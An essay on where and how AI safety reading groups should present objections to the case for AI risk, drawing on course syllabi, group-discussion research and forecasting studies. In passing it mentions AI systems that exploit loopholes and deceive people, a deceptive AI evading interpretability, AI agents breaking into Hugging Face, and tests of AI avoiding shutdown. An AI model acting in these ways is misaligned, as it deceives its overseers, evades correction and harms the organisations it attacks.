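A later version of the handbook replaced this part with "What do you think?", where readers reflect on their own view of the movement and its priorities. Counterarguments now share the space with readings on weighing evidence and forming independent impressions. The introduction also describes how GiveWell, which recommends charities, responded to complaints that it was making moral trade-offs on behalf of the people it wanted to help. It surveyed people like them about how they would make those trade-offs. Newcomers who see that an objection had results may be more willing to raise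 their own. But readings on how to think leave less time for readings by critics, and newcomers can learn to reason well without learning the best objection to premise 2.

Doubts about whether very capable AI is coming soon require almost no technical background and affect how urgent everything else in the course seems, so they belong much nearer the start than week 8, where they appear in one participant's notes on the Columbia AI Alignment Club's technical fellowship. Those notes, *CAIAC Papers Week 8* (2025), make a case for slow progress by comparing AI to nuclear power and quantum computing, which have developed over decades, and add that developers may run short of good training text, energy and chips. They also say that researchers have time to work carefully if AGI is ten to thirty years away. The same participant's notes on the first week, *CAIAC Papers Week 1* (2025), are about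 AI systems that exploit loopholes and deceive people.

MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, raises the critical questions in a strategy curriculum written for people who should already have taken an introductory course. It does so because it believes even junior researchers need to examine the impact of their work and look for blind spots. Researchers should return to these questions, but most people who take an introductory course never reach a programme like MATS, and those who do have already made at least one career decision based on their answers to them.

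### Just before participants give their own view

In April 2026, the outline of BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* course had no section on objections. Participants learned what drives AI progress, chose a threat to study from options such as catastrophic pandemics, and spent two and a quarter hours on how to prevent or withstand the dangers. They then planned their own contribution.

By September 2026, BlueDot had added a part called "Examining the objections" near the end of the fourth of the five units. "Your assessment of the situation" comes next, followed by the last unit, "Start Contributing". The third unit now ends with "Bring the arguments together", so participants assemble the case, look at strategies, examine the objections and then write down what they think. This order is good because participants already know the case when they examine objections to it, and they haven't yet planned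 a career based on it.

The outline lists headings but no readings, so it's unclear how much this heading covers. It comes after "Pacing and alternative strategies", so the objections could be to the case for concern, to slowing AI down, or to both. BlueDot rewrote much of the course at the same time, adding a part on how to respond to the Hugging Face attack. The part on objections may therefore have little to do with the participants who asked for more counterarguments in 2023.

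The part on objections is also probably short. If participants divided the unit's three hours of reading and writing evenly among its six parts, they would spend half an hour on objections, or 2% of a 25-hour course. That is long enough for one serious essay, and group discussion may add more time.

Some groups that copy BlueDot will miss the change. TAISI's *Alignment Fellowship F25* (2025) follows a different BlueDot course, on alignment, and none of its eight weekly topics is about objections. Organisers who rely on a central syllabus should check which version they have.

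### Debate every week

Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025) was an advanced seminar on AI safety in which students debated research papers. The instructors planned two panels of 30 to 45 minutes in each class from the second week on. In a full panel, one student presented a paper, two critics attacked it and two proponents defended it, and then the rest of the class joined in. Students signed up for two panels each and could present only once, so everyone had to attack or defend a paper at least once. The instructors wanted precise criticism, so a critic who found the experiments unconvincing had to say which experiment was missing.

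The students often practiced disagreeing, but mostly about whether a paper's evidence supported its claims. Someone could spend the term arguing about how to stop people from misusing chatbots without ever discussing whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A few of the suggested papers come closer to that question. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, for example, argues that training can produce a system with its own goals, so a panel on it would amount to a debate on premise 2. The suggestions also include studies of harms from tools already in use, such as legal research software, so students could encounter researchers with quite different priorities.

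A reading group would struggle to copy the whole design. One panel a week would take up 240 to 360 of the 720 minutes in a course of eight 90-minute sessions. Princeton's students prepared because the debates counted for 35% of their grade, while many reading groups promise members no work between meetings. An organiser could instead hold one or two panels a term, on papers that argue for a premise, and give the speakers time to prepare during the session.

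### Courses with no unit for objections

Many courses have no week or section for critics but may include objections elsewhere, so an organiser has to check the readings as well as the headings. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), in its week on testing AI systems for weaknesses, has an item about an unauthorised experiment on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their views. The item's label, "Change my mind", could be mistaken for an invitation to argue.

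MIT AI Alignment's reading group is a useful example because it publishes a detailed syllabus. The group had no unit for objections in spring 2026, and the summer outline has none either. The last week is about research and careers (MIT AI Alignment, *Week 8*). However, participants do hear more than one side on several questions.

By the end of the first week, participants should understand the main arguments for expecting AI progress to speed up or slow down. MIT AI Alignment's *Week 1* also includes a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that a single AI could suddenly race ahead of everyone else. The debate is only a further reading, though, and few people are likely to open it in a course with no work outside sessions.

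The sixth week has the clearest disagreement. It covers interpretability, which is research into what goes on inside an AI model, and ends with Neel Nanda's argument that interpretability will never reliably catch a deceptive AI. One learning objective in MIT AI Alignment's *Week 6* is to give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability for this purpose. In MIT AI Alignment's *Week 7*, on governance, participants consider the strengths and limitations of controlling access to computing power and assess how well American restrictions on chip exports to China have worked.

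The weeks on premises 2 and 3 are more one-sided. The four core readings in MIT AI Alignment's *Week 2* include OpenAI's report on training language models to follow instructions, which an optimist might well cite. But none of the readings presents the optimist's argument, and the objective is to explain how such training improves matters "while still leaving important gaps", so participants are told the conclusion in advance. All four core readings in *Week 3* are about how an AI could end up with bad goals or hide them. In the fourth week, participants have to explain why orthogonality and instrumental convergence are central to concerns about AI, but they don't have to consider whether either idea is true or how much it proves. None of that week's five core readings argues against the case for concern.

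So the course does include some objections. Participants argue about how fast AI will improve and what to do about it, but the core readings on whether it would have dangerous goals and the power to act on them all come from one side. *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* is similar. Its participants compare three very different strategies (pausing AI development, American dominance and international cooperation), but all three are responses to a danger that the course mostly takes for granted.

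MIT could change this without adding a week. In week 4, it could reuse the wording from week 6 and ask participants for the strongest case for and against expecting an advanced AI to seek power. It could then replace one of the five core readings with the part of Katja Grace's essay about power.

Ngo's archived version of the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum used discussion prompts instead of readings by critics. In the first week, participants could discuss the most plausible ways AGI might fail to transform the world, and how likely each was. A prompt like this adds no reading, but participants can raise only the objections they already know or can think of. Ngo also told participants they didn't need to think about the prompts in advance, so a group short on time could easily skip them.

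One of Ngo's exercises did include an objection. Some people have argued that general intelligence is a meaningless idea because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method does better than every other on all possible problems. The exercise gave his reply, that only problems plausible in a universe like ours matter, and had participants find three ways in which those problems are more limited. Participants were helping to finish a refutation and had no opportunity to decide whether it worked.

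*Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from an early Cambridge syllabus, puts objections next to the premises they challenge. "Will humans build goal-directed agents?", which Ngo later made optional, is required reading in the week on goals. The optional readings include an argument that an AI can have consistent preferences without pursuing goals in the dangerous sense, and a summary of Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI may take the form of many separate services. Most of the objections are optional, so many participants will probably never read them.

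| Course | Where participants meet disagreement | When |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Handbook, *Part 7* | Critics of the movement, with some replies | Seventh of eight parts |
| BlueDot, September 2026 | A part on objections | End of the fourth of five units, before participants' own assessment |
| Princeton University | Student critics and proponents of research papers | Most weeks, from the second |
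| MIT AI Alignment, 2026 | The pace of progress, interpretability and policy | Weeks 1, 6 and 7 |
| Ngo, archived | Discussion prompts on how a premise could fail | Beside the readings, if the group has time |
| *Technical AI Safety Reading List* | Texts that dispute a premise, mostly optional | Beside the premise |

### Before, beside or after the case

Putting critics first reaches the most people and shows sceptics straight away that the organisers take doubts seriously. But participants who don't know the premises can't tell which one an objection threatens. They also get the critic's version of the case before anyone has defended it, as students on the Finnish online course did with the paper-clip machine.

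If the objections come after the whole case, participants can see which step each one applies to and how much of the case would remain if it were correct. But anyone who has dropped out by then misses them, and the people who remain have spent weeks talking as though the case were sound. A participant who has already told the group about a plan to work in AI safety may find it awkward to change their mind in week seven.

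Placing each objection beside its premise avoids most of this. Participants have the argument fresh in their minds, and every week includes some disagreement. But some objections don't belong to one premise. Barnett and colleagues attack both premise 2 and premise 3, and Thorstad's main target is the conclusion. Grace's comparison with corporations only makes sense to someone who has seen the whole argument she is imitating. If participants meet objections only in separate pieces, they may also never see that a critic such as Narayanan has a coherent picture of how AI will develop that differs from the organisers' throughout.

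Facilitators should generally introduce an objection as soon as participants have the background to judge it. Doubts about whether very capable AI is coming can go in the first week. Objections to premises 2 and 3 belong in the same session as the texts that defend those premises, and objections to the conclusion should wait until participants have seen all four premises. The longest discussion of objections should come before any session on careers, because participants start to act on their beliefs when they reach the careers material.

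The right amount also depends on what the course is for. MIT AI Alignment wants participants to understand why the field matters and what researchers and policymakers are doing, which they could learn without reading any critics. The University of Southern California group wants participants to develop their own views about the risks rather than defer to others, so they need to know at least where the disagreements are. A group with this second aim will probably have to add objections itself if it borrows most of its readings from a course with a different aim.

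### A time budget

Suppose a course has eight weekly sessions of 90 minutes, or 720 minutes in all. Twenty people come to the first session and one drops out for good each week, so 13 attend the last.

A full 90-minute session on critiques in week 7 reaches 14 people and misses the six who have already left. Participants spend a total of 1,260 person-minutes on objections.

If the organiser instead uses 15 minutes every week for objections, all 20 people hear at least one. Attendance over the eight weeks adds up to 132, so the total is 1,980 person-minutes (132 × 15). Part of the increase comes from giving objections 120 minutes of the course instead of 90. Spreading the same 90 minutes evenly over the eight weeks would give 1,485 person-minutes, still 18% more than the late session.

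| Design | Session time used | Person-minutes | People who get none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full session in week 7 | 90 minutes | 1,260 | 6 |
| Full session in week 3 | 90 minutes | 1,620 | 2 |
| 15 minutes every week | 120 minutes | 1,980 | 0 |
| 10 minutes in weeks 1 to 6, then 45 in week 7 | 105 minutes | 1,680 | 0 |

Real groups can shrink faster than this. The Harvard and MIT programme lost more than half its participants within a term. At that rate, a group of 20 would end with nine, and a late session would reach even fewer people compared with an early one.

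The weekly design loses a lot of depth, which person-minutes don't measure. In a group that reads during the session, 15 minutes might allow five minutes to read about a thousand words and ten minutes to talk. With eight people, that is 75 seconds each. Someone can state an objection and someone else can reply, but the group has no time to find out whether the reply works. It won't get from Belrose and Pope's argument to Byrnes's answer and then to what they still disagree about.

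Supporting texts often get more time than that. In *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum*, a story about how alignment could fail gets 15 minutes of reading and 15 of discussion. *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, the plan for one group's opening session, sets aside 30 minutes for Nick Bostrom's paper on instrumental convergence. If an objection gets 15 minutes and a supporting text gets 30, the difference in time will make the objection look weaker, whatever its merits.

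Short slots for objections are also easy to lose. If the slot comes at the end of the session and the earlier discussion runs over, the facilitator will drop it, and after a few weeks the course will be one-sided without anyone having intended it. Placing the slot in the middle prevents this. Groups that spend half of each meeting reading have less time to make up for an overrun. Brown AI Safety Team's *Spring 2026 BAIST Policy Program Syllabus* (2026), for example, divides two-hour meetings into roughly an hour of reading and an hour of discussion.

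For most eight-week groups, the mixed design in the last row of the table is probably the best. It takes 15 minutes more than a single late session and reaches everyone. The ten-minute slots can cover objections to the premises in the early weeks and doubts about the proposed solutions, like Nanda's about interpretability, in weeks 5 and 6. Week 7 comes before the careers session, and its 45 minutes are enough for one substantial text and its best reply. The calculation assumes that the design doesn't affect who leaves. If early objections persuade a couple of sceptics to stay, or confuse others enough that they leave, that could matter more than any difference in the table.

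### Labelling how settled each claim is

The least demanding measure takes no session time and comes from a comment on a philosophy course about AI risk that Eleni Angelou taught to undergraduates in autumn 2023. She combined philosophy, AI safety and the study of science and society because she wanted an alternative to the standard curriculum. The 15-week course went from the basics of machine learning through superintelligence and consciousness to alignment and regulation, with no week set aside for critics.

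The commenter who noticed that nearly all the required reading came from one community wanted students to be able to distinguish three kinds of claim. Some are uncontroversial, some the teacher holds confidently although informed colleagues would dispute them, and some are only the teacher's best guess. An organiser can write the appropriate label beside each main claim in the syllabus. For example:

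- **Uncontroversial:** AI systems sometimes score well in training by exploiting loopholes that their developers didn't foresee.
- **Confidently held but disputed:** today's safety training wouldn't reliably remove bad goals from a much more capable AI.
- **Best guess:** any particular date for the arrival of AGI, or any single figure for the chance of catastrophe.

The labels should go on individual claims rather than whole texts, because one essay can easily contain all three kinds. The middle label is much more useful if it includes the name of someone who disputes the claim. A participant who reads "disputed by Belrose and Pope" can quickly find the argument. Labels also avoid false balance, since a syllabus can mark a claim as disputed without giving the other side equal space.

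The main risk is that organisers will label their own assumptions as uncontroversial. People who have spent years in the field may forget that others dispute these assumptions, and a facilitator with an hour's training may not be aware of the dispute. Someone outside the group, such as a machine-learning lecturer who doubts the case for concern, should check the labels before the course starts. Organisers should also update the labels each term.

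The same idea works for a whole reading list. The *AI Futurism Reading List* from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, opens with a warning that the selection is opinionated and concentrates on topics its staff work on. Its compiler suggests that readers consider whether they agree with each text and how well its predictions have held up. A student group could do the same in two sentences at the top of its syllabus. Participants would then know they were reading one side's selection, but they would still need to read the objections to judge whether that side was right.

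## Discussing the objections in the session

A group can learn nothing from Grace's essay even if it assigns the essay in the right week and labels every claim correctly. Whether participants take the objection seriously depends on the discussion, and the facilitator often has only an hour's training.

### Why assigned objections go unheard

*Bad omens in current community building* (Hawking, 2022), the essay with Alice and Bob, also describes a friend who criticised an introductory effective altruism course at the organisers' invitation. They thanked him but never returned to his criticism or tried to find an answer, and they went on to build on the claims he doubted. The friend later used the phrase "too EA" for something that appears to invite people to make their own choice but pushes them in one direction.

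A former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group described almost the opposite mistake in 2023, after resigning. In his parody of the introductory course, participants learn in week six that AI will kill everyone, then share their own views in week seven. If anyone criticises the movement then, the facilitator lectures them for several minutes in its defence. He admitted that he was exaggerating and that the facilitators were sometimes right, but he thought the parody was close to the truth, especially for groups run by excited beginners.

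These are individual accounts, one of them second-hand, and both are about effective altruism courses rather than AI safety ones. But both mistakes are easy to make. Hawking's friend got no answer, the Columbia participants got one before anyone had time to think about what they had said, and in both cases the objection made no difference to the rest of the course.

Facilitators can also discourage dissent without arguing against it. In the last week of a course he led, the former Columbia president asked his five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He spent his time getting those two to apply for conferences and further programmes, and didn't follow up with the other three. He now wishes experienced members would ask newcomers why they take AI safety seriously. Facilitators can do this every week by asking people who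 agree for their reasons as often as they ask those who disagree.

Some participants never voice their objections. The Finnish data scientist pointed out that when five people discuss five texts in 90 minutes, each person gets about three minutes per text. She also thought that facilitators can't tell real doubts from feigned scepticism. A participant who knows that the group expects critical thinking can ask a respectable question and keep quiet about the one that bothers her. One of the data scientist's mathematics professors had noticed that students asked nothing when they understood too little to ask a good question. He told them that "I did not understand anything" counted as a good question, which helped somewhat. A facilitator could similarly accept "I don't believe this, but I can't say why" as an objection.

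Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, had groups of three choose one of four job candidates. Each member knew things that the others didn't, and they could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew. When all three initially preferred the same inferior candidate, only 7% of groups chose the best one. When they disagreed at the start, 26% did if nobody had initially preferred the best candidate, and 62% did if one member had. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, one of which just compared preferences and stopped.

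A reading group has no set answers to consult, but its members know different things. One may have trained neural networks, and another may have worked for a regulator. If everyone just agrees with the case for concern, they may never mention what they know that counts against it. A facilitator can ask each member what they have seen in their own work that bears on the objection.

### The order of a session

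BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024), which BlueDot has since updated, includes a good exercise for finding out what participants think. They first spend five minutes voting individually on six statements, two of which are objections: "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs" and "We won't hand over control to systems we don't understand". They then spend ten minutes in pairs working out which beliefs led them to vote differently, and fifteen minutes talking as a group. At the end, each person writes down a takeaway, such as a changed opinion or a new uncertainty.

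Voting first makes it harder for people to agree with whoever speaks first. But participants have to supply the best version of each objection themselves, along with the best reply, and a group of newcomers may know neither. A group with 45 minutes and an assigned text can do better by taking things in this order:

1. A participant summarises the argument that the objection attacks (3 minutes).
2. Everyone reads about 2,000 words of the objection (10 minutes).
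3. Someone who disagrees with the objection states it, and the others correct them until its author would accept the statement (5 minutes).
4. The group works out which premise the objection threatens (4 minutes).
5. Everyone reads the best reply (8 minutes).
6. The group discusses whether the reply works (11 minutes).
7. Everyone writes down what they think is still unresolved (4 minutes).

If nobody can summarise the argument in the first three minutes, the group should spend the session understanding it and leave the objection for another week.

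It's easy to misstate an objection. For example, a participant might say that Grace thinks AI is harmless because it resembles a corporation. Grace wouldn't accept that, because she uses the comparison only to show that the usual argument has a gap. If someone in the group holds the objection, they can judge whether the participant's version is fair. Otherwise, the group can look for a sentence in the text that supports the participant's version.

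Identifying the disputed premise stops people from answering a different objection. Someone who says AI will spread slowly through the economy is not claiming that it will have good goals, so examples of AI systems with bad goals don't answer the objection.

If possible, participants should read the reply to an objection rather than hear it from the facilitator, so that they compare two texts and the facilitator's authority influences them less.

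The facilitator keeps a list of unresolved points and opens the next session with one of them. When a later reading depends on a premise that some members still doubt, the facilitator says so before the group starts that reading. This takes ten seconds, and the organisers failed to do it for Hawking's friend. In ten minutes, the group can state a short objection, find the premise and write down what they think of it. They can then discuss the reply a week later.

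### When the facilitator has no answer

A commenter on Hawking's essay thought few things would put off bright, curious people more than a facilitator who can't respond adequately to an objection they have just thought of. The commenter didn't expect a perfect answer on the spot. A facilitator can say they don't know, mention where people have discussed the point before, or say which later week covers it. If the objection is completely new to the facilitator, they can ask questions until they find the belief that the disagreement depends on.

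Facilitators need to know the common objections already, so organisers should give them a page of objections and replies before the course, but facilitators shouldn't read from it in the session. The commenter joked that stopping to check the script for an answer might be even worse than not having one.

When the facilitator can't answer an objection, they should write it down in the objector's own words and promise to report back the following week. They should do the research themselves, because people will stop objecting if they are given homework every time. If the facilitator finds a relevant text, they should read it before sending it and be able to say which part answers the objection, because a link alone isn't enough, as the data scientist's friends found.

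If the facilitator asks two people who work on the problem and neither has a good reply to an objection, the facilitator should tell the group this and say that the premise now looks weaker to them than it did. Admitting this also encourages other people to speak. Hawking advises organisers to assume that others find them more authoritative and harder to criticise than they realise. Organisers therefore have to ask for criticism or reward it in front of other potential critics, because being open to it is usually not enough.

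### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

If everyone in a group agrees, someone can be asked to argue the other side, as Princeton's seminar did with its panels. But when the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared this kind of role-play with real disagreement, real disagreement did much better.

She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could script all the messages that seemed to come from the other members. All the participants favoured a low sum. Some then faced a member who seemed to believe sincerely in a high one, while others faced a member who made the same arguments but whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter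 thought about both sides. Those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view, so an organiser who uses one may make members more resistant to objections rather than more open-minded.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it helps to know what a devil's advocate really thinks. Participants discussed a management problem and then listed as many solutions as they could. Some had faced a sincere dissenter. Others had faced a devil's advocate who they knew disagreed with the assigned position, who they knew agreed with it, or whose opinion they didn't know. Only the sincere dissenter led people to list more solutions and more creative ones, and even a devil's advocate who agreed with the assigned position did not have this effect.

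Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. This suggests that a facilitator who knows a participant has doubts should just ask what they think, rather than make them the official sceptic for the evening.

The participants in these two experiments read scripted messages on a screen, but similar evidence comes from real conversations. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent this.

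A devil's advocate may still be better than nothing. The reviews that Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues cite found that such techniques improve group decisions, though perhaps only because they give the discussion structure. Role-play can also add to real disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups became less inclined to persist with a losing investment when their members disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also has to propose an alternative. In 25 groups working on a planning task, devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer.

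All these studies measured thinking or decisions, but a reading group mainly aims to help people understand an argument. Arguing for a view may teach the speaker a lot about it even if the listeners learn little, so Princeton's students could have learned more from preparing their own attacks than from hearing other people's.

The best source of dissent is a participant who disagrees. Organisers can put one in every group by spreading the sceptics out. But a single sceptic has a much harder job among seven believers than among three, so two per group would be better if there are enough sceptics.

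A group with no sceptics can borrow a practice that Nemeth describes in Behavioral Scientist. At one investment firm, after a decision to buy a stock, someone spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then has to answer questions. Nemeth likens this to a clone of authentic dissent, though that is her judgement of one firm's habit, not an experimental result. A facilitator could write a page against the premise they feel surest of and let the group question them about it.

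### Structured controversy and invited critics

David and Roger Johnson, education researchers at the University of Minnesota, developed a method in which everyone argues both sides. *Academic Controversy* describes its five steps. Students prepare a position, present it, attack the opposing position while defending their own, swap sides, and write a synthesis that they can all accept. In an ordinary debate, each student defends only one position, in front of a judge.

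A reading group of eight could split into two groups of four, with two people on each side. Each group could spend 12 minutes preparing, 6 presenting, 8 arguing, 6 swapping sides and 8 writing something together, for a total of 40 minutes.

Johnson and Johnson say that considerable research shows their method produces better results than debate or studying alone, but they are assessing their own work and don't say in their article how large the benefits are. One experiment that compared the three used 72 sixth-graders, aged about eleven or twelve. The method also relies on assigned roles, so Nemeth's results are a reason to doubt that it will make anyone question their convictions. It is more promising as a way to learn the arguments, because a participant who has to swap sides can't rely on a caricature of the opposing view.

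The last step needs changing for a question like AI risk. If participants have to agree on a synthesis, they may settle for "AI is somewhat dangerous", which nobody in the room believes and no argument supports. They could instead write down exactly where they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

An invited critic believes the objection and can also answer replies to it. Nemeth's example is the Catholic Church, which began appointing devil's advocates to argue against proposed saints in 1587 and abolished the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he made the Church examine the evidence more carefully, but she offers nothing to confirm this.

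A student group's critic might be a machine-learning lecturer who doubts premise 1. The organiser should send the four premises in advance and ask which ones the guest rejects. Otherwise, the guest may spend the hour rebutting an argument that nobody in the room is making. Students may also be too polite to challenge a lecturer, so it helps if they read the best reply to the guest's objection beforehand. They should discuss that reply while the guest is still there, because if they wait until afterwards, they will hear only one side.

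### Whether facilitators should give their own view

Schoolteachers face the same question when they teach politics. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied it in *The Political Classroom*, which draws on a survey of about a thousand high-school students in the American Midwest. At the end of their course, 79% of students thought it was fine for teachers to share their personal views, and about 77% didn't think they would adopt a teacher's views from hearing them. Students disliked teachers who "push" or "preach". In *Freedom of teach*, an article in the student newspaper West Side Story, Hess says most students didn't mind hearing a teacher's opinion as long as they didn't see it as an attempt to indoctrinate them.

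People don't always know what has influenced them, so the 77% is weak evidence by itself. But Hess and McAvoy also found no evidence that classes moved towards their teachers' ideology. That is more reassuring, except for schools where students and teachers largely agreed from the start and so had little room to move closer. Many AI safety groups are probably like those schools.

Another reason not to rely too much on this research is that a facilitator may well influence newcomers more than a politics teacher influences students. Education Week (2025) reports a survey in which only 17% of students called educators "very influential" on their political beliefs, and parents mattered much more. But far fewer people have relatives with opinions about instrumental convergence than with opinions about politics.

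Even so, facilitators should usually say what they think. Participants will guess anyway, and a facilitator who stays silent still decides how much time each objection gets. McAvoy (2023) distinguishes sharing a view from advocating it. A facilitator shares a view by saying, "I'd put the risk at about 10%, and the slow-adoption argument is the one that worries me most," and advocates it by bringing up the 10% whenever somebody expresses a doubt. Facilitators should ideally wait until participants have written down their own answers, as in BlueDot's voting exercise, and then give the strongest reason for doubt along with their view, in the spirit of Warnick and Smith's soft-directive teaching.

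### Pushing back

A facilitator who is afraid of lecturing may call every comment an interesting perspective. Participants then don't learn which objections are good. One writer on AI safety outreach wanted organisers to invite disagreement and explore people's ideas, but didn't want a "kumbaya environment" where bad ideas get no pushback.

The distinction between settled and open questions helps here too. As McAvoy points out, a teacher who argues with a student who denies the Holocaust is correcting a mistake, not sharing a political view. Similarly, if a participant says that AI can't do any harm without a body, the facilitator should say this is wrong and mention the attack on Hugging Face. If the participant says AI will never be able to take over a country, the facilitator should ask for reasons and offer some in return, because informed people disagree about that.

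One AGI Safety Fundamentals facilitator, who had worked in machine learning, encouraged scepticism about all the material but corrected participants whenever their scepticism came from a misunderstanding. The group seemed to respond well, though only the facilitator reported this.

Newcomers may go quiet after a public correction, so the facilitator should also look for any part of the objection that the correction doesn't answer. Someone who thinks an AI needs a body may be getting at a much better question, which is how a computer program could keep control of factories and power stations while people were trying to stop it.

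### One objection, handled badly and well

Suppose a group is discussing whether an AI could escape human control. Ruth, who works in hospital IT, says, "I don't think we'll hand over control to systems we don't understand. My hospital took three years to approve software that reads X-rays."

A bad facilitator replies, "Great point, thanks. A lot of people think that at first. But the AI companies are racing each other, so they'll cut corners. Anyway, once the AI controls the power grid, what might it do next?"

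The facilitator has thanked Ruth while implying that she will grow out of her opinion. She was talking about hospitals, but the facilitator replied about AI companies. The next question assumes what she doubted, and she doesn't speak again that evening.

A better facilitator asks Owen, who disagrees with her, to state the objection. He says it is that nobody would be stupid enough to trust an AI.

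"No, plenty of people would," says Ruth. "But the places where mistakes kill people are the slowest to adopt anything, and an AI would have to control those places to be a real threat." Owen tries again, and this time she accepts his version. The group agrees that she is disputing premise 3, since everything she has said could be true even if the AI had terrible goals.

The facilitator then offers a reply. "Maybe nobody has to hand over control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't wait for permission."

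"They broke into one company, and people found out within days," says Ruth. "That's a long way from running a hospital."

Owen asks whether the hospital's suppliers are as careful as the hospital. Ruth doubts it but isn't sure. The facilitator admits to not knowing how much damage an attacker could do through the suppliers, and promises to ask someone who works in security. The group writes down the question of whether an AI could gain lasting power through careless organisations before the careful ones reacted.

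The following week, the facilitator begins with the security specialist's answer, which settles only part of the objection. The group then turns to a text about what an AI might do after escaping human control. "This author assumes an AI could escape," the facilitator says. "Ruth still doubts that, so let's read this as what would follow if she's wrong."

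## Measuring what the objections do to participants

Ruth's objection took up most of a session, and her facilitator can't tell from the conversation whether anyone understands AI risk better as a result. The best way to measure the effect of objections would be to randomly assign reading groups to a course with objections or the same course without them. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. The closest evidence comes from forecasters, machine-learning researchers, blog readers and the audience of a public talk.

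### Forecasters who argued for two months

Some people in AI safety assume that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments properly, and some sceptics assume the same about people who worry about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute tested both ideas in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

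Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays in favour of concern. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that events will probably settle by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the danger.

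The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had started taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Without a comparison group that skipped the discussions, nobody can say how far the estimates would have moved anyway.

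An earlier and larger project had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group changed the other's views much.

The two groups in the 2023 project seemed to understand each other. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side gave. But Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them, and some participants complained that it hadn't.

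Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100 (the medians were 90% for sceptics and 88% for the worried group). They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Their estimates of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

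One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, because they distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, while a no would reassure the worried group. On average, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is partly because someone who puts the danger at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that to 1%, since a 10% chance of believing 1% already averages out at 0.1%.

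This project gives organisers some reassurance. Thirty-one hours of work, including talking to capable sceptics, left worried researchers at 20%, so a week of objections probably won't overturn the convictions of people who have already thought hard about the subject. The project also suggests that facilitators shouldn't expect to win over informed sceptics by assigning more reading. But it didn't include newcomers, whose views are much less settled.

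### Essays, interviews and a public talk

Scott Alexander's experiment on his blog, Slate Star Codex, is the only one of these studies with a proper comparison group. He used the last digit of readers' birth dates to assign them one of five essays. Four argued for concern about AI, and the fifth, about whether we live in a simulation, served as a control. According to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, average concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and roughly two-thirds of the increase remained a month later. A commenter counted 3,627 people in the first survey and 2,347 in the second, so about a third didn't come back.

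Alexander also asked readers to rate separate steps in the argument. Their ratings of how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, while their ratings of how likely human-level AI was before 2100 rose only from 5.7 to 5.9. The four essays did not clearly differ in how persuasive they were, overall or on any one step.

None of the five essays argued against concern, so the experiment can't show how a critic's text would affect readers. But at least one of the four essays that expressed concern included objections in order to refute them. Its author, Lyle Cantor, explained in the comments that he had tried to state each claim, raise the most common objection and then answer it. One reader stopped at the passage where Cantor assumed she would expect a clever machine to see that paper clips are a stupid goal. She had never believed that and felt he was talking down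 to her. Organisers can avoid this mistake by asking participants for their objections before assigning any.

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented some of the arguments for concern. The researchers raised their own objections, for example that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch failures before release, or that humans don't have perfectly aligned goals either.

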